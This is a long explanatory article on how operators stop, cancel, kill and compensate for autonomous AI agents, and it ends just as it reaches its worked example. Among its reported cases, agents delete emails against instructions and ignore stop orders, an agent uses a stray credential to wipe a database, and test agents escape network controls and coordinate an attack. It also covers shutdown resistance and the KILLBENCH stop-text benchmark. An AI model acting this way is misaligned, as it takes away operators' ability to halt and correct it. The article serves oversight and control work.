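# Stopping autonomous AI agents: operator override, cancellation, kill switches and compensation

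## What stopping an AI agent involves

Stopping an AI agent means preventing it from taking its next action and dealing with the actions it has already taken. An AI agent is an AI model plus the software that lets it use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Examples include a coding assistant that edits a company's files and a program that reads a traveller's receipts and files the expense claim. The operator is the person or team with the authority to intervene while the agent runs.

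A chatbot that only answers questions hardly needs a stop control in this sense, because users can ignore an answer they dislike. But an agent can act outside the conversation, and if it has paid the wrong supplier, closing the window does not reverse the payment.

### From a model's output to an action

A language model produces text and cannot open a file or send a payment on its own. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out those actions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the harness as a layer that "turns model outputs into constrained actions".

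An agent works in a loop, described in *Planarian* (2026), a paper on saving and restoring the state of agents. The harness sends the model its context, which typically includes the task, a record of what has happened so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns text, which may include a request in a fixed format, such as a request to send a certain message to a certain address. The harness interprets the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

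The harness can check the request against a set of permissions before it runs the tool. Gertler and colleagues count this permission model as one of eight components of a harness. It sorts actions into those that go ahead automatically, those that need a person's approval and those that the harness refuses. They distinguish it from the sandbox, an enforced boundary around the files, networks and programs that the agent can reach. Either one can fail while the other holds. For example, an agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete every file in its working folder.

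A model's request to pay $4,000 is only text until the harness acts on it, so an operator who controls the harness can block the payment without the model's cooperation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also assigns reasoning to the model and execution to the harness. Gertler and colleagues point out that advanced coding agents now write parts of their own harness code and configuration, which blurs this separation somewhat, so designers have to protect it.

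The meaning of "harness" is not settled either. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. It uses "harness" narrowly, to mean the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under. The wider sense is more useful for stopping an agent because it includes all the software that holds the tools and permissions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also uses the wider sense, and includes the rules for when execution may stop among the harness's jobs.

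A tool is software that the harness can run for the model. It may be a command on the local machine or a remote service such as a payment system. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that submits receipts from a business trip. Without tools, it can read the receipts but cannot file them. To use a remote service, the harness normally presents a credential (a password, key or token), which the service checks before accepting a request. The service will usually act for any program that holds a valid credential, even if the operator believes the agent has stopped.

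Some of an agent's work happens later or somewhere else. A queued job is an instruction that the harness has handed to another program to carry out later, such as sending an email at nine the next morning. That program may run on a different computer and have no further contact with the agent. A sub-agent is a second agent that the first one starts and gives part of the task. In Anthropic's products, several sub-agents can work in parallel, and Anthropic acknowledges that users no longer see such work as a single thread of actions. In April 2026, it was still exploring how best to let people follow and steer this work.

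### Kinds of intervention

People use the word "stop" for several operations that leave the agent and the outside world in quite different conditions. Suppose an expense agent like Anthropic's has twenty receipts to submit and is working on the ninth.

*Pausing* holds the run between actions and keeps everything needed to resume it. The operator might pause the agent once the ninth receipt is in, look up the company's limit on hotel bills, and then decide whether to let it continue.

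*Cancelling*, or graceful cancellation, ends the run for good, but in an orderly way. The operator tells the run to stop, the harness lets it reach a safe point within a time limit, and clean-up follows. A safe point is a moment between actions when the run can stop without leaving an operation half done. In this case, the agent finishes submitting the ninth receipt, deletes its temporary files and exits.

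*Immediate termination* cuts off an agent's execution or access at once, without giving the run time to finish its current step. A kill switch is a control that triggers it. If the operator kills the process while the ninth receipt is uploading, nobody can tell at first whether the expense system received it.

*Revoking access* withdraws the agent's credentials or permissions but may leave the agent running. For example, if an administrator disables the agent's account on the expense system, the model may keep producing submissions, but the system will reject each one. Revoking access without warning also counts as immediate termination, because the agent has no chance to finish what it was doing.

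All four concern what the agent does next, but the operator may also have to deal with what it has already done. *Restoring a saved state* replaces files, records or the agent's own working notes with an earlier copy. If the agent has misnamed every file in the receipts folder, the operator puts back the copy from an hour ago. What this can undo depends on where the change was made. *Planarian* divides the state of an agent's environment into that of the local machine, meaning its files and running processes, and that of external services on the network. Restoring a saved copy of the machine resets the local state but doesn't remove a claim that is already in the accounts department's system.

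To correct that claim, the operator needs *compensation*, a new action that counteracts a completed one, as a refund counteracts a payment. If the agent has claimed the same hotel bill twice, the operator files a correcting entry. Compensation need not restore the earlier state exactly. In this case, the accounts show both claims and the correction. Engineers who plan for this divide a long task into steps and pair each step with its compensating action, an arrangement called a saga.

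*Resuming* continues a paused or interrupted run from its saved record. Gertler and colleagues describe a research agent that saves its progress after each stage and later continues from its notes. The expense agent would likewise continue with the tenth receipt without resubmitting the first nine. This works only if the record is right. If the harness last saved its notes just before the ninth receipt went through, the resumed agent may submit that receipt again.

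An operator can also redirect an agent, which means changing its instructions and letting it continue. All these commands reach the agent through the override channel, which includes the check that a command comes from someone with authority, the delivery of the command, and the software that carries it out.

### The industrial emergency stop

Kill switches are much older than AI agents. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, begins with the red button beside an escalator. Perez explains that the hazard there is obvious, anyone present may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe. Even so, people may fail to press it when they should, or press it without cause, which can injure riders. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the steps caught his shirt. Riders passed him for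 more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

The second danger is more acute with factory machinery, because a heavy machine that halts abruptly can drop or throw what it is holding. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), a guidance paper on the red mushroom-shaped button against a yellow background, therefore states that the device must stop the hazardous functions as quickly as possible without creating further risks.

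These aims can conflict, and IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2016). They differ in what happens to the power supply of the machine's actuators, the parts that produce motion. The last column below gives the nearest equivalent for an AI agent, which is an analogy and not part of the standard.

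| Stop category | What happens to the machine | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and the stop is uncontrolled | Immediate termination |
| 1 | The machine makes a controlled stop under power, and then the power goes off | Graceful cancellation, after which the operator revokes access |
| 2 | The machine makes a controlled stop, and the power stays on | A pause, with the agent's credentials still valid |

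Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page for users of the company's robot arms, describes stops with and without power. A category 0 stop cuts power to the arm. Categories 1 and 2 keep the power on during the stop because a controlled stop requires it. In a category 2 stop, the arm stays on its planned path as it halts, and its motors remain powered afterwards. An AI agent similarly needs its credentials while it stops, because it cannot withdraw a draft order or release a booking after the operator has revoked them.

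The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the particular machine. As the one exception, IEC allows the power to stay on after the machine has halted if cutting it would create a risk, provided that something monitors the standstill and safely removes the power if the machine moves again.

The standard's other requirements concern the stop command more than the machine's motion, and they apply fairly well to software. A single human action must be enough to trigger the emergency stop, which must override every other function in every mode of operation. The stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand at the device that gave the command. The reset only permits a restart, and starting the machine again takes a separate decision.

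The standard also treats the emergency stop as a complement to other protective measures, which must come first. Many of these measures work without a human decision. The European Commission includes pressure mats, light curtains and laser scanners among them. These devices interrupt the machine's movement, but they do not count as emergency stop devices and cannot replace one. The equivalent for an agent is an automatic defence, a control that blocks, limits or stops the agent without a human decision, such as a sandbox, spending limit or monitoring program.

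Stopping an AI agent differs from stopping a machine because the agent's activity may be spread over several computers that belong to different organisations. A drill press stops being dangerous once its power is off and the drill is still. Perez ranks stops by increasing difficulty, starting with the escalator, then the process plant, which has to shut down in sequence, the railway, where a stop affects a whole network, and finally AI agents, whose activity he calls distributed. He argues that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere.

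The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. Perez also finds that such rules rarely give enough detail on questions such as what counts as a safe state. That is easy to decide for the drill press, but harder for an agent halfway through a set of purchases and messages.

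### An example: the conference agent

The following case is invented. An organisation has given an agent the job of arranging a conference. The harness has credentials for the organisation's payment account, customer database and email, and it can start sub-agents. So far the agent has done six things:

1. It has placed a free hold on a venue.
2. It has paid a $4,000 deposit, refundable less $200.
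3. It has changed 120 customer records.
4. It has emailed 120 invitees.
5. It has sent a $2,500 catering order, and the reply has not arrived.
6. It has queued a sub-agent to book hotel rooms.

The operator now orders a stop.

The venue hold, the deposit, the changed records and the emails are complete, and no kill switch can undo them. The harness sent the catering order, but nobody on the operator's side has confirmation that it succeeded or failed. The caterer may be buying food or may never have received the order. The agent has not booked any hotel rooms yet, but the instruction to book them is in a queue, and ending the conference agent's own process may not clear that queue.

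So the operator has to work out what will still happen after the order to stop, and what they must do about what has already happened.

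## The points at which an agent can be stopped

An operator can stop an agent at seven points. The table lists them from the model outwards, with the people who usually hold each control.

| Stop point | What the operator does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | Tells the model to stop | Anyone who can write to the agent |
| Harness loop | Sets the harness to make no more calls to the model or its tools | The organisation that runs the harness, or the vendor of a hosted agent |
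| Tool gateway | Refuses the agent's tool requests | The organisation's platform or security team |
| Credentials | Revokes the agent's passwords, keys and tokens | Administrators of the services that accept them |
| Process or container | Kills the running program | The administrator of the machine |
| Network | Blocks the machine's connections | Network administrators or the cloud provider |
| Model service | Withdraws the agent's access to the model | The account holder and the model's provider |

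A message to the model is an obeyed stop, which works only if the model responds by requesting no more actions. All the other stopping points are enforced stops, in which something outside the model blocks the action whatever the model outputs. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can still use its tools.

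### Telling the model to stop

When an operator sends a message, the harness adds it to the model's context, and the model reads it the next time the harness calls it. Any tool already running continues in the meantime. The message does not remove any of the model's tools, so the model may stop, or it may reply that it has stopped and then request another action.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran into this problem in February 2026. She had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. Instead, it began moving hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the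 Mac mini that hosted it and stopped it by killing all the processes there.

The press accounts rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog on February 23. Yue explained that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces older context with a summary to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* gives the same explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files. She was not sure whether she had missed one.

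Compaction explains why the agent started without approval, but not why the later stop messages failed. The harness may have held them in a queue while commands ran, or the model may have read them and carried on. Afterwards, the agent wrote the approval rule into its memory file. That may help, but the rule is still an instruction that the model has to follow, and it would not have given Yue a way to stop the agent from her phone.

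Her options depended largely on how she had set the agent up. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly found, from 695 documented incidents, that what people can stop or undo depends on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement. Whoever deploys the agent decides this, so two users running the same model on the same task can differ in whether they are able to stop it.

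Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the August 2026 interim advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests repeating critical instructions during long tasks, because context compression may remove them. The advice also tells organisations to combine prompting with technical and operational controls rather than rely on prompting alone.

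### Learning to avoid interruption

Training can make a system less likely to accept a stop. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong make this argument about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

Suppose a robot earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. Whenever it rains, its operator switches it off and carries it inside to keep it dry. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside, so the robot learns to stay indoors. If it could disable the off switch, it might learn to do that too, because it would then keep the reward it loses when interrupted.

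Whether interruptions bias what an agent learns depends on the learning method. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow it, so a forced interruption need not lower the estimate. Sarsa learns from the actions that actually follow, including forced ones, so interruptions can bias its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under their definition, Q-learning is already safely interruptible and a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

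The argument applies most directly to a system that keeps learning while people use it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, so stopping the conference agent would not in itself change the model. Developers could still introduce the problem if they later trained the model on runs in which a stop had reduced its reward. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, and the House of Lords Library cites a study in which models disobeyed commands in a hypothetical corporate setting.

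### KILLBENCH

A website owner may need to stop someone else's agent. They cannot access its harness or the machine it runs on, but they can change the pages it reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text in a web page can stop an agent that is carrying out a harmful task.

The benchmark has 550 harmful prompts covering eight kinds of task, such as harassment, collecting personal data and scanning a site for vulnerabilities. Each prompt uses one of ten known techniques for getting round a model's refusals. The researchers ran four versions of the agent: an ordinary text agent, one that also processes images, one told to ignore any stop signal in a page, and one built on a model with its safety training removed. They used four mainstream models for the first three versions.

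Lee and colleagues tried four kinds of text: a handwritten command, a legal notice, a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to cause refusals, and AutoGuard, a passage they selected through repeated trials on other models. They always put the text in the second page the agent visited, which let them test whether the agent halts after reading the text (compliance) separately from whether it reads the text at all (delivery). On a real website, an agent might never open the right page, so they treat their results as an upper limit.

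Some models refuse a harmful task before they reach the text, and the main measure allows for this:

conditional halt rate = K / (1 − R)

Here K is the share of all runs in which the agent halts as soon as it encounters the text, before any harmful action. Runs that halt later, with part of the harmful task done, do not count. R is the share of all runs in which the model refuses before encountering the text. If 30% of runs end in an early refusal and 35% halt at the text, the rate is 35/(100 − 30), or 50%.

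The conditional halt rate, averaged across agents and models, was 47.1% for AutoGuard, 46.3% for the handwritten command, 22.6% for the legal notice and 3.7% for the optimised string. The rate varied widely by agent and model. AutoGuard reached 98.1% with the image-processing agent running on Grok-4.3, but averaged 16.4% with agents instructed to ignore stop signals. Across all four texts, the rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4.

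The researchers also ran 250 harmless tasks on GPT-5.2 to see whether the texts would leave legitimate agents running. The table compares these tasks with the harmful runs on the same model. The halt rates in the table are shares of all harmful runs, without the correction for early refusals.

| Text in the web page | Harmful runs halted at the text | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
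| Handwritten command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |

The handwritten command stopped about half of the harmful runs and nearly all of the harmless work. AutoGuard did better, but it still reduced legitimate agents' successes by almost three-quarters. Lee and colleagues suggest placing such text only on sensitive pages, such as account settings and payment forms, to limit the effect on legitimate agents.

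Attackers also hide instructions in web pages to take control of other people's agents, so developers try to make agents disregard such text. An agent that does so reliably might also disregard a website's stop text. Lee and colleagues accept that a kill switch of this kind would have to work despite those defences.

KILLBENCH covers only web agents, ran each combination once and measured halting without checking whether the harmful task would have succeeded. It is still good evidence that stop text is unreliable, since even the best texts failed in about half of the runs that reached them. A website can use such text as an extra safeguard, but an operator who controls the harness has much better options.

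### Stopping the agent from outside the model

The harness loop is usually the best place to begin. The operator sets a stop flag, which the harness checks before every model call and tool request. The conference agent would then send no more emails and make no more payments through that loop. A request already in progress could still finish, and the hotel job would stay in its queue. The harness also tracks which step the agent has reached, so it can check for a safe stopping point during any grace period the operator allows.

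This control works only if the harness is running properly and the agent cannot change it. Coding agents sometimes write parts of their own harness, as Gertler and colleagues observed, so the flag and the code that checks it should be stored where the agent has no permission to edit them. If the harness implements "stop" by sending the model another message, the stop works only if the model obeys it, even when the operator sends that message by pressing a button.

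A tool gateway is a program that receives tool requests from the harness, checks them and passes them on. The operator can set it to refuse every request from the conference agent, or to refuse payments but still let the agent cancel the venue booking. The model keeps running and may keep producing requests, which cost money to generate but have no effect beyond the gateway if refused. Requests for tools that the harness runs locally might not pass through the gateway.

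An agent that can run its own commands and holds a payment key may also bypass the gateway and contact the payment service directly. To prevent this, the NCSC suggests using a proxy, an intermediary program that adds the key to each approved request so that the agent never holds it.

When an operator revokes an agent's credentials, the service that receives the agent's requests refuses them. This works even if the operator has lost contact with the harness, and it affects every program that uses the same credential. If the hotel sub-agent shares the conference agent's payment key, it loses access too. But the payment company will still process a payment that it accepted a minute before the key was revoked.

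An agent may also have more than one way to access a system. Turner reports that the NCSC lists API keys (codes that identify programs), OAuth grants (permissions to use an account without its password), SSH keys (for logging in to other machines) and open sessions. Disabling a password may leave an open session working, and some tokens remain valid until they expire. The NCSC therefore recommends giving credentials the shortest practical lifetime.

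The operator may not know about every credential the agent can use. In *Containing AI agents of chaos*, Vallas describes an agent at the company PocketOS that found a credential with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to wipe the customer database and its backups in nine seconds. Revoking only the credentials that PocketOS had issued to the agent would have left this one active.

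An operator can end the running program by killing its process, as Yue did to stop OpenClaw. Many agents run in a container, an isolated environment that holds a program and its files, and the operator can kill everything inside it at once, including the harness and any local tools. Programs on other machines keep running, and so does any local program the agent started outside the container.

The process may also restart after it is killed. Engineers often design services to survive the loss of a machine, and *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that they plan for someone pulling the power supply. Server software may treat a killed agent as one that crashed and start a replacement, so the operator also has to turn off automatic restarts.

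### Cutting off the network and the model

A network block stops the agent from sending new requests to outside services. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the block also cuts the agent off from the model. But programs on the machine keep running, so a script the agent has already started can go on deleting local files. The block does not cancel the catering order, because that left the network before the operator acted.

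Withdrawing access to the model service stops new model outputs. The operator can revoke the key that the harness uses to call the model, or the provider can suspend the account. Ordinary software can still carry out decisions the model has already made, so the queued hotel booking might go ahead if it needs no further model call. Some harnesses switch to a second provider when the first is unavailable, in which case the operator has to withdraw access to both.

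The NCSC's advice covers both cut-offs. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to August 20 and reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice followed several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports that in July a government-backed safety assessment identified 19 cases across ten test runs in which agents acted on real people or organisations.

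The NCSC says that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. Turner reports that, besides stopping the AI process, the organisation may need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agent and the infrastructure that runs the model. The NCSC also advises organisations to separate the agent's execution from the model service and supporting systems where possible. An operator could then cut the link to the model without shutting down the machine that holds the agent's logs.

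The way to stop an agent depends on where its model runs. The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no external network access with a locally hosted model. At the strictest level, the operator has to stop the local model or the agent's process, because there is no outside connection to cut and no outside provider to suspend the account.

Vallas, who works for the cybersecurity vendor Goldilock Secure, proposes a physical network disconnection that security software could trigger when it detects suspicious behaviour. He argues that human incident response is too slow for agents, but his article offers no test results. Like any other network block, a physical disconnection cannot recall a request that has already left.

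### How much to stop

A stop order needs a scope, which may be one run (a single execution of a task), one agent, all copies of an agent or a whole model. If the conference agent is also arranging a separate workshop, the operator can end the conference run in the harness and let the workshop run continue. Stopping the agent itself, for example by disabling the account it works under, ends both runs.

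Revoking an agent's access is easier if each agent has its own identity, as the NCSC recommends. If the conference agent and an expense agent shared a payment key, revoking it to stop a bad deposit would also stop travel reimbursements to staff.

Stopping all copies of an agent requires finding every place where it is running. A vendor may have to do this if a faulty update affects all its customers. Stopping a whole model interrupts every agent that depends on it, including agents that are working properly. A provider can stop a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that other people have downloaded, such as the altered model that Lee and colleagues used in KILLBENCH.

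A wider stop disrupts more unrelated work, but a narrow one may leave the problem running. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cyber-security tests got past controls on their internet access and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Homeland Security News Wire, an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and some 700 took part in the attack. An operator who ended one run would have left hundreds of others active.

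Like Perez, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across several computers and have no single plug to pull. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it aimed to build "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It would still need to show that such a procedure can find and stop every agent involved.

### Sub-agents and scheduled jobs

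To stop a run completely, the operator has to find everything it started. The harness can make this possible by giving each run an identifier and attaching it to every sub-agent and scheduled job the run creates. If a sub-agent creates another, the new one needs the original identifier too, along with a record of which agent created it.

For the conference agent, the operator would proceed as follows:

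1. Block the run from creating any more sub-agents or jobs.
2. Search the queues and running programs for the run's identifier.
3. Cancel the hotel job and stop any sub-agent that has already started.
4. Search again and check that nothing remains.

The operator has to block new jobs before cancelling the old ones, because otherwise a sub-agent might create another job during the cancellation. Without the identifier, the operator can't pick out the hotel job in a queue that may hold work for many agents. The operator could then clear the whole queue and disrupt the other agents, or leave the queue alone and risk paying for the rooms.

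Closing an agent's app may also fail to cancel its scheduled tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its general-purpose agent. Willison noted that if the desktop app is closed when a task is due, Cowork skips the task and runs it automatically when the user reopens the app. Closing the app therefore only delays the task, and the user has to cancel the schedule to stop it.

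### What developers disclose about stop controls

Buyers may struggle to find out which of these controls a product has. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents. Its category on autonomy and control includes emergency stops, approval requirements and monitoring. The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries.

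The gaps were most common in two other categories: safety and evaluation, and the way agents interact with outside systems. Of the 240 safety-related entries, 135 had no public information. These totals don't show how many agents lack a documented emergency stop. The index uses "none found" when the researchers found no public information and "none" when they confirmed that a feature was absent, so a missing description doesn't prove that a product has no stop control.

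A description also does not prove that the control works. Staufer and colleagues used public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents' behaviour. Homeland Security News Wire recommends that organisations run a stand-down drill before they give an agent access to their systems. In the drill, they order the agent to stop, then check that it has lost its access and that all its activity has ended. The drill should also cover groups of agents, because testing one agent would not show whether the others carry on.

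## Immediate termination compared with graceful cancellation

An operator must decide how abruptly to stop an agent, as well as where. Immediate termination is faster, but it can leave work half done and no record of how far the agent got. Graceful cancellation allows time to finish and clean up, but the agent can do more harm in that time.

Operating systems offer both graceful cancellation and immediate termination. Linux controls programs by sending them signals. According to the Linux manual's *signal(7)*, a program can respond to SIGTERM, the termination signal, with a handler, which is a function its developer wrote for the purpose. The handler might finish writing a file and then exit. A program can also ignore SIGTERM, but it cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, so an operator who sends SIGKILL does not depend on the program's code.

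### What happens when an operator kills an agent

If the operator sends SIGKILL to the conference agent's harness, the harness stops immediately and none of its clean-up code runs. Temporary files stay on the disk, and a customer record that the harness had locked for editing may stay locked. Anything the harness held only in memory, such as a list of the actions it had completed, is lost.

The Linux manual describes sending a signal to one process or to every member of a process group. If the operator kills only the harness, a script that the harness started may keep running, so killing the whole group is safer.

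The caterer's system may still accept the order after the harness stops, but no process is left to receive the reply. Revoking the agent's credentials has a similar result. The harness still runs, but it may be unable to check the order because the caterer's system no longer accepts its key.

A killed agent may also restart, especially if it runs on durable execution software, which saves each step so that a long task can survive a crash. One such system, Restate, records every step in a journal and uses it to retry and recover the agent after failures (Restate, *A remote control for your agents*, 2026). If an operator kills the agent on one machine, it may therefore continue from its last recorded step on another. To end the run, the operator has to cancel or kill it in Restate itself, using the identifier that stays with the run through crashes and retries.

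### How a graceful cancellation proceeds

Cancellation takes longer because the harness has work to do before it exits. A full procedure has six steps:

1. The harness records the order to stop.
2. It refuses to start new actions.
3. It lets the current action finish or time out.
4. It saves the state of the run.
5. It runs the clean-up.
6. If the time limit expires before the harness has finished, another program terminates the run.

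The harness should record the stop order somewhere that survives a crash. If it keeps the order only in memory and crashes during the clean-up, its replacement will have no record of the stop and may carry on with the task.

Refusing new actions is hard because the model may already be writing its next request when the stop order arrives. An essay on tianpan.co, a software engineering site, describes a user who presses stop at that point and sees the action go ahead anyway. It recommends that the tool layer check the agent's permission each time an action executes, and that cancelling withdraw that permission. For irreversible actions, the essay suggests splitting the work into two steps. For example, a tool would prepare an email, check again that the run still has permission, and then send it. Developers would have to do a lot of work to build this into every such tool, and the essay includes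 no measurements of how well it performs.

The clean-up itself consists of actions, such as removing the hotel job from its queue. If the harness blocks every action after a stop, it will block these too, so it needs a separate, narrower permission for clean-up that allows cancelling a booking but not making one.

The third step can take up most of the time limit. Suppose the stop had come earlier, when the conference agent had emailed 50 of its 120 invitees, at half a second per email. If the developer had written the mailing as a single action, the remaining 70 emails would take 35 seconds. With a limit of 20 seconds, the harness would send about 40 more before termination cut the mailing off. If each email were a separate action, the harness could stop after the one it was sending.

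### What current software provides

Several widely available systems have both an orderly and a forced stop. Temporal and Restate are both durable execution software. Temporal's *Interrupt a Workflow Execution* compares its two stop commands to SIGTERM and to killing a process, and Restate's *Managing Invocations* describes a similar pair. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* covers the stop controls in Eino, a framework for building agents. These controls first appeared in an early test version and may still change. The Agent Client Protocol is a standard for messages between an agent and the program through which a person uses it, such as a code editor. Its *Cancellation* page explains how either side can withdraw a request.

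| Software | Orderly stop | Forced stop | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | SIGTERM, which the program can handle or ignore | SIGKILL, which the program cannot block | A handler that cleans up, and a time limit before SIGKILL |
| Temporal | Cancel, which records a request and lets the code respond | Terminate, which gives the code no chance to respond | Clean-up code, and regular progress signals from long tasks |
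| Restate | Cancel, which raises an error at the next waiting point | Kill, which runs no compensation | Compensation code, and a way to stop detached jobs |
| Eino | Cancel after the current model call or tool calls | Immediate cancel | A time limit, and an option that includes sub-agents |
| Agent Client Protocol | A cancel request, which the receiving program need not support | None | The stopping itself, and any clean-up |

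Graceful cancellation sends a request, and the developer's code determines how the agent responds. An answer in Temporal's user forum, under *Workflow Cancellation vs Terminate*, notes that code can ignore a cancellation by catching the error and not passing it on. A cancel command therefore guarantees very little if the agent's developer never wrote code to handle it.

Most of the differences are in where the software can interrupt a run. Temporal divides a task into a workflow, which holds the plan, and activities, which do the individual jobs. A long activity can receive a cancellation only if it sends heartbeats, which are short signals that it is still working. If the mailing to the invitees were one activity without heartbeats, it would send every email before it stopped. Temporal's Java tools also offer "local" activities, which do not currently support cancellation.

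In Restate, a cancellation takes effect at the next await point, a place in the code where the program waits for a result. Restate illustrates this with a program that takes a payment, refunds it if an error occurs, and then notifies the customer. The result depends on when the cancellation arrives:

- If it arrives just before the payment step, the payment does not run, but the error still triggers the refund code. That code has to cope with a payment that never happened.
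- If it arrives during the payment, the payment finishes and the refund follows.
- If it arrives just after the payment, the program still sends the notification. There is no later await point in the example, so the order would stand and the customer would have paid.

An operator could press the same button in all three cases and get a different result each time. Developers need to test for this, and tianpan.co recommends cancelling a test run at every boundary: between steps, during a tool call, after an action has succeeded but before the agent receives the result, and during the clean-up from an earlier cancellation.

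Eino lets the caller choose when to interrupt an agent. CloudWeGo lists three modes: cancel immediately, cancel after the current model call, and cancel after all the current tool calls. The caller can combine the last two to stop the agent at whichever point comes first. If a model call is in progress, the agent then stops when that call finishes. If a payment is already under way, the agent stops after the payment tool has returned.

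An agent stuck in a long tool call may never reach either point, so CloudWeGo advises developers to always set a time limit. When the limit expires, Eino escalates to an immediate cancel. An operator can also escalate in stages, for example by ordering a graceful stop and then an immediate one three seconds later. In Eino's loop for agents that run continuously, a stop command with no options waits for the agent to finish its current turn.

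Sending SIGTERM again has no further effect on a Linux program that is blocking it because, according to the Linux manual, the system keeps only one pending copy of the signal. To escalate, the operator has to send SIGKILL.

### Stopping the work an agent has delegated

Cancelling an agent may not stop the work it has delegated to sub-agents. In CloudWeGo's Eino framework, the cancel command affects only the top-level agent unless the developer selects a recursive option. CloudWeGo advises leaving that option off when in doubt, which is the wrong default for an operator who is trying to stop everything.

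Restate passes a cancellation down through all the calls that a run is waiting on. The cancellation reaches the lowest-level tasks first, and each task runs its compensation before the task above it does. But one-way and delayed calls are detached from the run that started them, so they go ahead whether the operator cancels the run or kills it. The conference agent's hotel job is also detached from its run. If the harness had queued it as a delayed call in Restate, the operator would have to find its identifier and cancel it separately.

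The Agent Client Protocol permits a program to cancel nested work but does not require it. In the protocol's example, a person cancels a task while the agent is running a search command and waiting for permission to read a file. The agent sends a cancel request for each, the editor confirms both, and the agent reports that the whole task has ended as cancelled. The cancellation rules do not undo completed actions, so if the command had been deleting files instead of searching, any already deleted would stay deleted.

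### Confirming that the agent has stopped

A control panel that shows "stopped" as soon as it has sent the command may be wrong. According to Restate's *Cancel an invocation*, a successful reply to a cancel command can mean either that Restate has cancelled the run or only that it has added the signal to the journal for the program to process later. Restate adds that in rare cases a cancellation does not take effect and the operator has to repeat it. Cancelling cannot work if the program that should handle it is unreachable, so the operator then has to use kill.

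The same gap exists in the software that runs the models. NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation Architecture* describes Dynamo, which spreads model requests over many machines. Dynamo counts the cancellation signals that each machine receives, but the count does not show whether the model stopped generating. Dynamo also has a command named "kill", which does not guarantee immediate termination despite its name. It expresses a preference for ending without delivering the remaining output, and some model software may not support it.

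Other systems give the operator more information about the outcome of a cancellation. Eino reports whether the cancellation succeeded, the time limit forced an immediate cancel, or the agent had already finished. Under the Agent Client Protocol, a program that supports cancellation must answer the original request with either a valid result, which may be partial, or an error code that marks the request as cancelled. Until that answer arrives, the requester should assume that work is still going on.

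Even a forced stop may not end everything at once. According to one answer in the Temporal forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server ends the workflow immediately but does not notify the machines doing the work, so tasks already running there continue. Another thread, *Difference between Cancel and Terminate in Workflow*, appears to contradict this by stating that terminating a workflow cancels its activities, and a user there reports an activity that received the cancellation error. Both can be true if the activity receives the cancellation later, for instance at its next heartbeat. Forum answers are weaker evidence than documentation, but an operator should not assume that a terminated workflow's activities ended at the same moment. Restate's *Kill an invocation* also warns that killing a run does not guarantee the consistency of its stored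 state, its calls to other services or its other side effects.

### The conference agent at the moment of the stop

Suppose the conference agent's harness keeps a log on another computer, recording each request before sending it and each reply when it arrives. When the operator orders the stop, the situation is as follows.

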